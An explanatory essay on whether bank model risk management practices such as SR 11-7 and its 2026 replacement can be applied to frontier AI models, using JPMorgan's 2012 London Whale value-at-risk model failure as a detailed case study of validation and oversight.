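# Applying bank model risk management to frontier AI: SR 11-7, the London Whale and independent validation

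## Bank models, model risk and general-purpose AI

Model risk management is how a bank controls the risk from the calculations it relies on. It covers how people build them, who checks them, and what the bank does when one turns out to be wrong. In the United States it took its modern shape in April 2011, when two federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance. Bankers usually call this guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The supervisors asked banks to list their models, have people independent of the developers check them, and monitor how they perform in use.

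SR 11-7 was written with tools such as credit scores and measures of trading risk in mind. Banks have since started using very different, general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models summarise phone calls and draft documents, and at a few banks they can carry out transactions. Whether practices designed for a credit score also work for these models is an open question. It matters in practice because in April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes such models.

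### What counts as a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has one component that delivers data and assumptions, a second that turns them into estimates, and a third that puts the estimates into a form the business can use.

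A credit score illustrates all of them. The lender collects facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. A formula multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score or a probability that the borrower will stop paying. Statisticians set the weights by fitting the formula to old loans whose outcomes the bank knows. A loan officer or software then compares the score with a cut-off. Some inputs can be opinions, such as a banker's rating of how well a small company is managed. The 2011 definition still covers such a model if its output is a number.

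Trading desks rely on a different figure, value at risk (VaR). This is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 5%. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average close to zero, one line is enough to compute it:

95% VaR = 1.645 × volatility × exposure

Exposure is the amount of money at stake. Volatility is the standard deviation of the daily returns, a measure of how widely they scatter. The multiplier is 1.645 because a quantity that follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5% of the time. For a portfolio of $100 million with a daily volatility of 1%, the 95% VaR is $1.645 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on 12 or 13 days in a year of 250 trading days. VaR does not measure how large those losses will be.

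Most of the errors that can occur here come from the volatility, which can't be observed directly. Someone has to estimate it from past prices, which means deciding how far back to look and which prices to trust. If the estimate is half what it should be, the VaR drops to about $820,000, and the portfolio looks half as risky although its positions haven't changed. If a bank sets its trading limits in terms of VaR, the same mistake lets traders double their positions. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it underestimates how often large market losses occur.

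### Model risk

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused, the two causes the Federal Reserve and OCC identified in 2011. Errors can enter at any point from a model's design to its installation in the bank's computers, through a bad theory, an unrepresentative sample, a shortcut in the arithmetic or poor data. The halved volatility in the London Whale case was such an error.

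A bank can misuse a model that has no errors. A credit score that works well for car loans may mislead a bank that starts using it for mortgages. Misuse can also begin without any decision by the bank, when its customers or markets change but the model doesn't. A manager can misuse a sound VaR figure by reading it as the most the bank could lose in a day.

The supervisors expected model risk to grow with a model's complexity, uncertainty about its inputs and assumptions, the breadth of its use and the size of the decisions based on it. They also asked banks to assess risk across all their models together, since models that share data or an assumption can fail at the same time. This shared risk matters more for AI than it did for credit scores, because a bank may build hundreds of tools on one outside company's model. The supervisors did not think validation (checking whether a model performs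 as expected and where its limits lie) could remove the risk, so they wanted banks to limit how people use even a well-validated model and to consider other information alongside its results.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), narrowed the definitions of a model and of model risk. A model is now a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rule-based software. Model risk is now the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 text also listed damage to a bank's reputation. This second change matters little for VaR, but it could matter a good deal for a system that talks to customers or briefs the staff who do, since a wrong answer may hurt the customer long before it shows up as a loss to the bank. The broader definition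 is therefore more useful for judging AI.

### How a general-purpose AI model differs

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many tasks without being built for each one. The most capable are called frontier models. The general-purpose models that banks use are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text.

To train a general-purpose AI model, developers start with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it an enormous quantity of text. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. Further rounds of training reward it for following instructions and completing tasks. Developers do not write out rules for the model to follow when, for example, it summarises a complaint about a mortgage. The model acquires this ability in training,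 along with thousands of others, some of which the developers discover only afterwards.

Credit scores and language models both get their weights from data. But people chose the credit score's variables and the shape of its formula, so a reviewer can check whether each weight makes sense. If missed payments raise an applicant's score, something is wrong. A reviewer of a VaR model can also recompute the figure from the formula. A language model's parameters don't correspond to named variables in this way, and no formula exists for what a good summary should contain.

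Language models also differ from credit-scoring models in their input. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of fields, each with a known range, and the 2011 guidance told developers to test a model over a range of values, including extreme ones. That test is hard to apply to a language model because it takes free text, and it is hard to define an extreme value for something like an email. Customers can phrase the same question in many ways, and any document an employee pastes in also becomes part of the input.

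A language model can also give different outputs for the same input. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model summarising a phone call has written "the client is calling about a", and gives 60% to "disputed" and 25% to "declined". Two runs on the same call may choose different words there, and the rest of each summary will build on that choice. An operator can set the software to always pick the most likely fragment, which removes most of the variation, though tiny rounding differences in the vendor's computers can still change the result when two fragments are almost equally likely. By contrast, a VaR calculation should give the same answer every time it is run on the same inputs, and any variation is a fault.

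A bank usually uses a frontier model through a vendor's service. It sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back, without ever having the model's parameters or seeing its training data. *Citigroup AI agent pilot underway for 5,000 workers*, from Constellation Research, reports that Citi uses Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude models. Banks were buying models from vendors before frontier AI, and the Federal Reserve describes the use of vendor products as widespread. It also acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind them. Frontier models are new in that the vendor trains them for general use, with no particular bank's purpose in mind, and can replace them with newer versions on its own schedule.

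An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. It may use the same model that drafts emails, but developers add software that lets the model's output trigger an action, such as a database search or a payment, and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. An agent's mistake may therefore take effect before anyone notices it, unlike a mistake in a draft that someone reads first.

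It is debatable whether any of this is a "model" in the supervisors' sense, even by the wording of 2011. A draft email is not a quantitative estimate, and in a footnote to the 2011 guidance supervisors placed more qualitative approaches outside its scope, while adding that banks should still control them rigorously. Other uses come much closer to the definition. In July 2026 JPMorgan researchers described eight agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that sort market conditions into four types and adjust an investment portfolio accordingly. Their final output is a set of portfolio weights, which is as quantitative as a VaR figure. The same general-purpose model can therefore fall inside or outside the definition, depending on how a bank uses it.

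### What banks use these systems for

The largest deployments are tools for employees. In July 2026 Bank of America (2026) announced generative AI features for EricaAssist, a system that more than 18,000 of its customer service representatives use during phone calls. It summarises why the client is calling, gathers relevant information and recommends next steps, taking into account the employee's role and the client's relationship with the bank. The guidance appears in under three seconds, and the bank says this saves nearly a minute per call. Bank of America calls EricaAssist an agent, but the functions it describes only produce advice, which the employee can follow or ignore but has little time to check during a call.

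Citi's tools reach more people and handle a wider range of tasks. When Citi brought them to Australia and New Zealand, it said they could summarise and compare documents, answer questions about them and help draft emails. Citi's *Introducing AI Agents* (2026) reports that some 180,000 employees had access to the bank's AI tools by April 2026 and that more than 80% of those employees used them regularly. It also introduces Arc, a platform on which the bank's developers build agents, at first for specific and well-defined uses.

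JPMorgan, the bank in the London Whale case, took a similar path. JPMorganChase (2025) reported that LLM Suite, its in-house platform for language models, went from no users to 200,000 within eight months of its release in the summer of 2024. Piepszak (2026), the chief operating officer, wrote in *Letter to Shareholders* that the bank had recently added an agent that employees can use to get help and "take action across the firm".

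Fewer agents operate a bank's own systems, but these are past the demonstration stage. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reports that BNY, a New York bank that holds and moves securities for other institutions, had 134 "digital employees" working alongside about 48,100 people in February 2026. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) explains that each can be a bundle of agents with its own login and email address. Each has a human manager who trains it and checks the quality of its work. Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026) reports that agents at UBS send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day and can carry out a trade or transfer once an adviser approves it. It also cites a June 2026 KPMG survey in which 51% of banks were already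 piloting agents.

Most of these figures come from the banks themselves, and they measure reach and speed. The announcements don't include how often the summaries are wrong or how often employees overrule the advice, which are the first numbers a model validator would ask for.

### 2011, 2012, 2026

Supervisors issued SR 11-7 on April 4, 2011, before the London Whale losses, so it was not a response to them. In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Others in the market nicknamed one of the office's London traders the London Whale because his positions were so large. In January of that year, the office had switched to a new value-at-risk (VaR) model. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model, but its spreadsheets contained an error that understated volatility.

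The guidance therefore cannot have been a response to the case. The agencies attributed it to supervisory and industry experience over the preceding several years, which included the 2008 financial crisis. It also built on guidance the OCC had published on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The London Whale is useful because it shows how a large and sophisticated bank validated an important model while the guidance was already in force.

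SR 11-7 outlasted the London Whale affair by more than a decade. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017, and all three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change, says the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies took no position on whether the old practices work on such models. They left each bank to decide on suitable controls and said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

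The remaining question is whether each practice carries over to a frontier model unchanged, needs a substitute, or has no substitute. The answer probably varies by practice. A bank can list the models it uses without knowing how any of them works internally. It can test a VaR model by counting the days on which losses exceeded the model's figure, since each result is known by the next evening. There is no correct summary of a phone call to check a language model's version against, so someone has to find another way to judge it. A reviewer can recompute a VaR formula, but it is not clear that a language model contains anything to recompute.

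## The London Whale risk model: what went wrong and what review missed

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a VaR model that a reviewer could have recomputed. It ran in spreadsheets, and the person who built it worked for the bank. The bank's Model Review Group approved it even though it contained an incorrect formula.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and JPMorgan Chase each investigated the losses, and their accounts agree on most of the events and differ mainly about motive. The subcommittee interviewed the people involved and obtained the bank's e-mails, which it listed and reprinted in its hearing record, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Its chairman, Senator Carl Levin, then set out the findings in a letter to the bank regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).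 The bank assigned its own investigation to a Management Task Force. It announced the Task Force's report in a filing to investors, *Form 8-K* (JPMorgan Chase, 2013), where it cautioned that regulators might take a different view of the facts.

### Why the office wanted a new model

The Chief Investment Office invested the bank's excess deposits. Its London traders also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives that grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. These figures are notional amounts, the face value of the debt the contracts refer to, so they are much larger than the amount the bank expected to lose.

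Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, in proportion to their risk-weighted assets. Riskier positions count for more in this total, and a large bank computes part of it with its own models. In late 2011 JPMorgan's management told the office to reduce its total. Selling positions would have done that, but the traders estimated that it would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Ina Drew, who headed the office, later told the Subcommittee that she had asked them to reduce the total without a fire sale.

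On December 22, 2011, Javier Martin-Artajo, the office's head of credit and equity trading, sent Drew estimates that new models would cut risk-weighted assets by about $7 billion, while changing the positions would cut them by only $2 billion. Of the $7 billion, $5 billion would come from the comprehensive risk measure (which estimates a portfolio's worst-case loss over a year), $1.5 billion from VaR under stressed market conditions and $0.5 billion from ordinary VaR. In January, Bruno Iksil, the trader the market called the London Whale, circulated slides that put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion under the bank's standard model and $20.9 billion under the office's own. Patrick Hagan, the office's senior quantitative analyst, had supplied the lower number. He told the Subcommittee he thought it was unrealistic because the bank's central research group might never accept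 his changes.

Hagan had been working on new VaR models since the early summer of 2011, when Martin-Artajo asked him for versions that would give lower results. In October Martin-Artajo asked for another, the model that failed. It computed the 95% VaR that the bank used for its daily trading limits and published in its quarterly reports. The bank used a different VaR model, at a 99% confidence level, for its capital calculations, so a lower figure from the October model would mainly let the traders take more risk within their limits. Hagan said he had been under pressure to produce the model quickly, and he finished it in two months, while the portfolio was growing and its VaR was approaching the limit.

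The office had an argument that the old figures were too high. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about 5 days in 100, and Hagan pointed out that the bank had not had one such day in the previous year. If days are independent, the chance that a correct model goes 250 trading days without such a loss is 0.95^250, or about 3 in a million. Real trading days are not fully independent, but the old model was probably too cautious for the bank in 2011. It was not necessarily too cautious for the credit portfolio, which had grown more than tenfold that year.

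The bank later said it developed the new model to comply with Basel 2.5, a set of international capital standards, and that staff expected it to capture the portfolio's risks more accurately. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the purpose was to produce a lower risk figure. Both accounts can be true, because Hagan and his managers seem to have believed that the old model overstated their risk, and they also needed that to be true. People in that position are unlikely to search hard for errors in a new model that reports less risk.

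### The breach and the approval

In January 2012 the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the bank-wide limit on four consecutive days. Bank staff traced the increase to an index of companies with weak credit, in which the London traders had been adding positions since late December. JPMorgan's rules required a business that breached a limit to start reducing its exposure at once, unless the people responsible for the limit granted a one-off approval.

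The request for an exception went up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who replied "I approve", and the bank temporarily raised the limit. Staff had attached a forecast that the new model would cut the office's VaR on the January 18 positions by 44%, to $57 million, which implies about $102 million under the old model. So the people who approved the exception knew that the bank planned to end the breach by replacing the model, and roughly how much lower the new figure would be.

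The Model Review Group had not yet finished its work. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* recounts from the Task Force's report that on January 23 the trader Hagan reported to told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation" and in the central research group. The Task Force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up in response and may have become more willing to overlook flaws. This finding is more credible than most statements about pressure because the bank made it against its own interest.

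The reviewers did notice the most important weakness. They wrote in a draft of their review that staff computed VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which made the process "error prone" and hard to scale up. They also had doubts about the data, because the office valued some contracts with prices from outside dealers, and on certain days these differed widely from the prices used by JPMorgan's investment bank. The reviewers gave the office an action plan that asked it to re-examine its data, look for other sources and verify the prices on the days with large gaps, and then told it to go ahead.

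The office expected final approval of the new model on Monday, January 30, and arranged for it to produce the official value-at-risk (VaR) figure for the previous Friday. The bank's VaR fell from $161 million on Thursday to $108 million on Friday, which was below its $125 million limit. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs puts the fall for the credit portfolio alone at 50%.

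The drop was larger than the bank's staff had predicted. In one e-mail that week, staff estimated that the new model would lower the office's VaR by roughly $39 million, from more than $115 million to about $76 million. In another, the estimate was about $30 million. The whole bank's VaR fell by $53 million. The comparison is rough, since the VaRs of a bank's parts don't add up to the VaR of the whole, and the traders were buying every day. Still, someone checking the first day's output against the forecast would have had reason to ask questions.

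The bank kept using the model for more than three months, despite another warning in April. Staff found a problem with the market data and calculated that the office had understated its VaR by about $10 million on each of five trading days. In May, after losses had mounted, the bank concluded that the model was not working properly and went back to the old one. It restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, almost double the $67 million it had first reported.

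Investors had not known in April that the first figure came from a different model. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* reports that the bank said it had no duty to tell them. The bank argued that no model change had legally occurred, because it had already reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report. Levin objected that by omitting the change the bank had concealed an increase in risk. The bank's argument may be sound as securities law, but a reader who compared the April figure with earlier quarters would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and VaR disclosures exist largely to allow that comparison.

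### Dividing by the sum

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that a formula error in one of the spreadsheets had lowered the VaR. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous case study that draws on the Task Force's report, says the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

The formula measured how much a market rate had moved from one day to the next. Suppose a rate goes from 100 to 110. Hagan meant to divide the change by the average of the two values:

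10 / 105 = 9.5%

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

10 / 210 = 4.8%

Dividing by the average is reasonable because it gives a rise from 100 to 110 and a fall from 110 to 100 the same size, whereas ordinary percentages would make the rise 10% and the fall 9.1%. The spreadsheet divided by the sum, which is twice the average, so its answer was always half the intended one.

These daily moves determine the VaR. The reviewers called the method HVaR, which usually stands for historical VaR. A model of this type applies the market moves of each past day to today's portfolio and calculates the gain or loss. It then ranks the results, and the VaR is the loss that only the worst 5% of days exceed. A position that loses $1 million for every 1% rise in the rate should show a loss of $9.5 million on the day in the example, but the spreadsheet would show $4.8 million. If every past move is halved,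 every loss in the ranking for such a position is halved too, and so is the VaR.

An error like this is hard to see in the output. A negative volatility or a blank cell would have attracted attention at once, but halved moves keep their signs and order, and they look ordinary in a calm market. Still, it takes little skill to find the mistake by working through a single row with a calculator and comparing the result with what Hagan intended. His intention served as a specification, a statement of what a model should compute that is precise enough to check the model against.

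The error probably does not explain the entire fall in VaR, even though it halved the measured moves and the VaR also fell by half. If it did, the new method would have had no effect, which is unlikely because the office had commissioned it to get lower figures. Neither investigation divided the fall between the two causes. The Task Force thought the error had probably halved volatility and lowered VaR, but it could not say by how much. It did not know whether the error affected every instrument, and changes in the estimated correlations between instruments would have offset part of the effect. In a portfolio of opposing bets, an error that halved the moves on only one side of a hedge would stop the two sides from cancelling properly, and could even raise the VaR.

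The forecast of a 44% reduction doesn't isolate the method's effect either, because it came from running the new model, quite possibly with the error already in it. In September 2012 JPMorgan introduced another VaR model, which lowered the office's figure by about 20%. If Hagan's method without the error had also lowered it by 20%, the error would have had to cut the remainder by 37.5% for the figure to fall by half overall. This is only an illustration, since the September model was different and the positions had changed, but it shows that a sound revision and a serious error can together produce a fall that looks like a single effect.

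### How much of the loss the model explains

A low VaR allowed the traders to buy more without breaching the VaR limit. The portfolio tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion in notional value, and according to Levin the old model would have shown it in breach of both limits. Drew stopped the trading on March 23. The bank first put the first-quarter loss at $719 million and later added $660 million. By December the total loss exceeded $6.2 billion, so more than three quarters of it came after the end of March, on positions the office already held.

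The model removed a warning that the office would probably have ignored, as it ignored the others. The portfolio breached its five risk limits and advisory thresholds more than 330 times between January and April 2012, compared with six times in the last quarter of 2011. One limit capped how much the portfolio's value could change if credit spreads (the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of default) widened by a hundredth of a percentage point. The portfolio exceeded this limit on 71 trading days in a row, by more than 1,000% at the end. When a colleague told Drew in February about a breach of the limit, she replied that she did not remember the limit and that it was out of date.

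Another model, the comprehensive risk measure, gave a much stronger warning. At the end of February it estimated that the office could lose $6.3 billion over a year, more than three times its estimate seven weeks earlier. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the office, called the result "garbage". The research group that ran the measure defended it and attributed the increase to $33 billion of new credit derivatives. Because the loss came to $6.2 billion, Levin treats the forecast as accurate in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs letter, and Weiland agreed in his testimony.

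The measure estimated a loss that should occur in only one year out of a hundred, so an actual loss of almost the same size within months does not show that the estimate was accurate. It could as easily mean that the estimate was too low. But the warning was useful even if the number was wrong. The office could see from it that its risk had risen steeply, and why, about three weeks before the largest purchases, but spent the time disputing the calculation.

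The traders also concealed losses. Many of these derivatives had no single market price, only a range between what dealers would pay and what they would charge. The traders had normally valued their positions near the middle of the range. When the portfolio began to lose money, they moved to whichever end of the range favoured the bank. An internal e-mail in March put the gap between reported and realistic losses at $600 million to $800 million, and the bank later corrected its figures by $660 million. Two internal reviews had found the practice acceptable because the prices stayed within the range. The mismarking also makes it less clear whether back-testing, which compares a VaR figure with actual daily losses, would have exposed the formula error, because the recorded losses were too small.

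Correct volatilities would have shown a larger risk in February and March, which might have led to another argument about limits. Judging by what happened that spring, the office would probably have won it. The error contributed to the loss, but fixing it probably would not have prevented most of the $6.2 billion.

### Coding, testing, follow-up and incentives

The formula was coded incorrectly, and the way staff ran the model made such errors likely. According to the Task Force's description, quoted in Business Insider, they copied and pasted data from one spreadsheet to another every time they ran it. They also typed in trading data by hand and repeatedly corrected the formulas that linked the spreadsheets. Each correction could introduce another mistake, a risk the reviewers had warned about.

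The new model relied on a set of analytical tools called West End, which contributed to the malfunction. Neither the Model Review Group nor the regulators had tested these tools. Later in 2012 the OCC, the bank's main regulator, examined how JPMorgan managed its VaR models. It found that the Model Review Group was not fully aware of how the bank implemented or used them, according to findings quoted by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The reviewers could therefore have judged Hagan's method fairly as he described it without knowing what the spreadsheets did. Forensic Legibility similarly argues that the bank examined whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to who was proposing it.

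The conditions attached to the approval also failed because nobody enforced them. Under the action plan, the office was supposed to automate the calculation, but according to CFO magazine, the bank never upgraded its systems to do so. The Task Force found that neither the reviewers nor the office's own risk staff had checked on progress. Meanwhile, the model was in daily use. The reviewers could have set the approval to expire on a fixed date if the office was still using spreadsheets. They could also have kept the old model running alongside the new one until the automation was complete, which would have produced two very different VaR figures every day.

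The OCC's examiners found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its own reviewers had disapproved. The bank's Chief Investment Office had also used an earlier VaR model for several years without the required internal approval, because the model's developers never supplied the documents the reviewers requested and the reviewers did not raise the matter with senior management. The reviewers had approved some other models after finding significant deficiencies in them, which the OCC took as a sign that the review group lacked stature within the bank.

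By the time of these findings, the 2011 guidance had been in force for more than a year. It asked for effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The OCC concluded that the Model Review Group could not provide this. Expertise was probably the smaller problem, since the January reviewers identified the manual process and the doubtful data within weeks, but they lacked the standing to make the office wait.

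That weakness mattered because the modeller reported to a trader whose limits depended on the model, and the people who wanted a lower number also set the pace of its review. Similar incentives shaped how the office used its capital models. Two models covered most of its credit derivatives, one for index contracts, which cover a whole basket of companies, and the other for tranches, which cover a slice of the losses on a basket. On March 21, 2012, Hagan proposed that the bank divide the positions between the two models to get the lowest capital charge, and treat the division as "a matter of labeling". He did not regard this as abuse, because he thought the capital rules were so arbitrary that finding the best result was part of the calculation.

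Several colleagues told him not to put such ideas in writing. The bank's research analysts then worked with him on the plan. They let the office choose an initial split that minimised the charge. Each position then had to stay where it was, but the office could still assign new trades with the charge in mind. Even if the models had been flawless, the bank would still have reported less risk on the same positions, and a reviewer who checked only the calculations would have missed this.

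JPMorgan and the Senate drew different lessons. In its July presentation, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase blamed poor judgment, poor execution and a failure to escalate problems. The remedies it listed in the January 2013 filing included better model governance, more regular reports to the board on significant model approvals, and a clearer statement of the independence and stature the board expected of risk staff. Levin described the same events as manipulation. The e-mails partly support him, because Martin-Artajo openly stated the aim of getting lower figures. But they don't show that anyone planted the formula error or knew about it before May, and the bank's account of careless implementation fits the error better.

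The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate new or revised models that substantially lower a bank's measured risk. Regulators could apply this rule without knowing the formula or assuming that the lower figure is wrong. It would have applied to JPMorgan's model a week before the switch, when the 44% forecast was already circulating in e-mails. The OCC did not object to the change at the time. JPMorgan had not submitted the model for approval because it did not plan to use it for regulatory purposes.

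In his letter, Levin also asked regulators to bar unconventional modelling techniques until a bank showed that they were at least as accurate as the ones they replaced, and to consider requiring standardised models for capital calculations. Standardised models would make this kind of manipulation harder, but they would also expose every bank to the same mistake at once. Investigating large reductions avoids that risk, but it requires old and new figures in the same units. A bank that replaces one language model with another has such figures only if it has built its own test and run both models through it.

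## What the 2011 guidance asked of banks and what replaced it

The 2011 guidance contained rules that should have stopped or at least delayed JPMorgan's VaR model. If reviewers found significant deficiencies, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the bank not to use the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints. Control staff could grant temporary exceptions, with safeguards such as a timetable for finishing the validation. The supervisors described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk". They also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, which fits the London traders. JPMorgan's reviewers saw the manual spreadsheets, let the office use the model anyway and never checked whether the problems were fixed.

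The rules are easier to follow on an ordinary model, such as a credit score that a bank builds for its car loans.

### A credit score from design to approval

Developers start by clearly stating the model's purpose, which determines what counts as an error. For this score, the purpose might be to estimate the probability that an applicant for a car loan will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years.

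The developers then need data, say 60,000 past car loans whose outcomes the bank knows. The supervisors expected developers to show that their data suit the model and to record where the data don't represent the bank's customers. Credit scores nearly always have one such gap, because the bank knows whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. If it uses the new score to approve people it would once have turned away, it is estimating risk for a group missing from its data. More data of the same kind won't close the gap, so the developers have to document it and the bank has to allow for it.

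After fitting the weights, the developers test the score on loans they set aside and try extreme inputs to find where it fails. They document the model and these tests in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with the model can understand how it works, its assumptions and its limits.

In the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depended on validators' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the volume of car loans has the wrong incentives, however competent. Influence is harder to observe, and the supervisors suggested looking for cases in which a validation had led the bank to change a model or its use. Developers could do some of the validation, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and carried out further checks.

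Validation had three parts. In the first, the evaluation of conceptual soundness, validators examine the score's design and the evidence behind it. They ask whether each variable belongs in the formula, whether the old loans still resemble current applications and whether another method would have done better. They also do a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. If raising an applicant's monthly income from $4,000 to $4,050 cuts the estimated probability of default from 8% to 3%, the score is unstable around that point, and the bank should not rely on it there.

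### Monitoring and back-testing

Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the score. It includes process verification, which means checking that the data and the computer code are still right. If the application form switches from monthly to annual income, for example, every applicant will appear to earn twelve times as much, even though nobody has changed the formula. Monitoring also includes benchmarking, which means comparing the score with an alternative, such as one from a credit bureau. If the two scores differ, the bank should investigate, but the difference doesn't show which one is wrong. Agreement is mildly reassuring, though less so if both scores rely on the same data.

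The supervisors also wanted banks to study overrides, the cases in which a loan officer goes against the score. If the applicants whom officers approve despite a low score repay as reliably as other borrowers, the officers probably know something that the score leaves out.

Outcomes analysis compares the estimates with what happened. Suppose the bank lends to 5,000 people, each with an estimated default probability of 4%. It should expect 200 defaults. If the borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of that number is

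√(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 14

and about 95% of the time the count should fall between 173 and 227. A count of 260 would be more than four standard deviations too high. Chance is then a poor explanation, but the model may still not be at fault. Borrowers do not default independently, since a recession hits many of them at once, and the true range is wider than the formula suggests. The supervisors acknowledged that back-testing doesn't always give an unambiguous answer. They asked banks to work out whether a discrepancy came from a missing factor, some other error in the model or randomness.

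A score can also rank borrowers correctly but get the level of risk wrong. Suppose it predicts default rates of 2% for the safest group and 6% for the riskiest, and the actual rates are 3% and 9%. A bank can still use the score to pick the safer applicants, but if it sets interest rates from those predictions, it will charge both groups too little.

These results take two years to arrive. Until then, the bank can track early signs, such as the share of borrowers who miss one of their first three payments, but the supervisors did not accept such measures as a substitute for the full test. The supervisors also asked banks to review every model at least once a year. If the developers adjust the score, the bank should compare the old and new versions' forecasts with the same outcomes before switching to the new one.

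### Records, vendors and oversight

The bank enters the score in its model inventory, along with the score's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. A version for motorcycle loans gets its own entry if it needs a separate validation.

The same principles applied if the bank bought the score from a vendor. The supervisors told banks to require test results, a clear account of the product's limitations and evidence of how the vendor had developed it. Because a bank might not see the code, it could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It also had to monitor the score on its own loans and have a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the product or went out of business.

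The board, or people acting for it, approved the bank's model risk policies and reviewed them every year. Internal audit checked that the rest of the system worked. Auditors checked that the validation of the car-loan score had taken place on time, that the model inventory was complete and that the validators had an incentive to report problems, but they did not repeat the validation. Such an audit should have found the 40 disapproved VaR models that JPMorgan was using in 2012.

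### What changed in 2026

The 2011 guidance was 21 pages long, and its replacement is 12. The agencies kept effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but removed most of the instructions on how to carry them out.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | A "complex" quantitative method; the list of theories no longer includes mathematical ones |
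| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Banks | All, in proportion to size and model use; the FDIC added a $1 billion threshold in 2017 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Code and spreadsheets | Checks on code; a warning about spreadsheets | Neither |
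| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, the bank's own validation and a contingency plan | Understanding, validation and monitoring; no mention of a contingency plan |
| Internal audit | A list of specific tasks | A general duty to judge whether practices are rigorous and effective |
| Failure to comply | No statement, but repeated references to supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

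The main addition is a method for deciding how much work to put into each model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now ask banks to judge a model's materiality from its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on it. A score used to decide $2 billion of car lending is material. A model that forecasts how many people will visit a branch probably isn't, and the bank may just list it and watch for changes that would make it material. The 2011 guidance also told banks to put more effort into models with more impact, but as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, it gave them no framework for identifying those models.

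The guidance on independence changed less than Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) suggests. Orrick describes a notable shift, in which the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review, regardless of how the bank is organised. But supervisors in 2011 also wanted to judge independence by actions and outcomes. The new guidance does drop the practical advice, such as tying validators' pay to the quality of their work.

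In a change that could matter more, the agencies now accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before its validation is complete, if the bank informs the relevant people of the model's limitations and adds controls. The 2011 guidance also allowed early use, but mainly where data were lacking. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office could easily have claimed an urgent need in January 2012, when it was over its VaR limit.

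In June 2025, before reputational damage was removed from the definition of model risk, the Federal Reserve Board dropped reputational risk from bank examinations. A notice added to *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced the old guidance, records the Board's decision.

### Legal force

Both documents are guidance, not law. They set out what supervisors consider good practice, and a bank can depart from them without breaking any rule. But the same supervisors examine the bank and can criticise what they find, so few banks would ignore the guidance without good reason.

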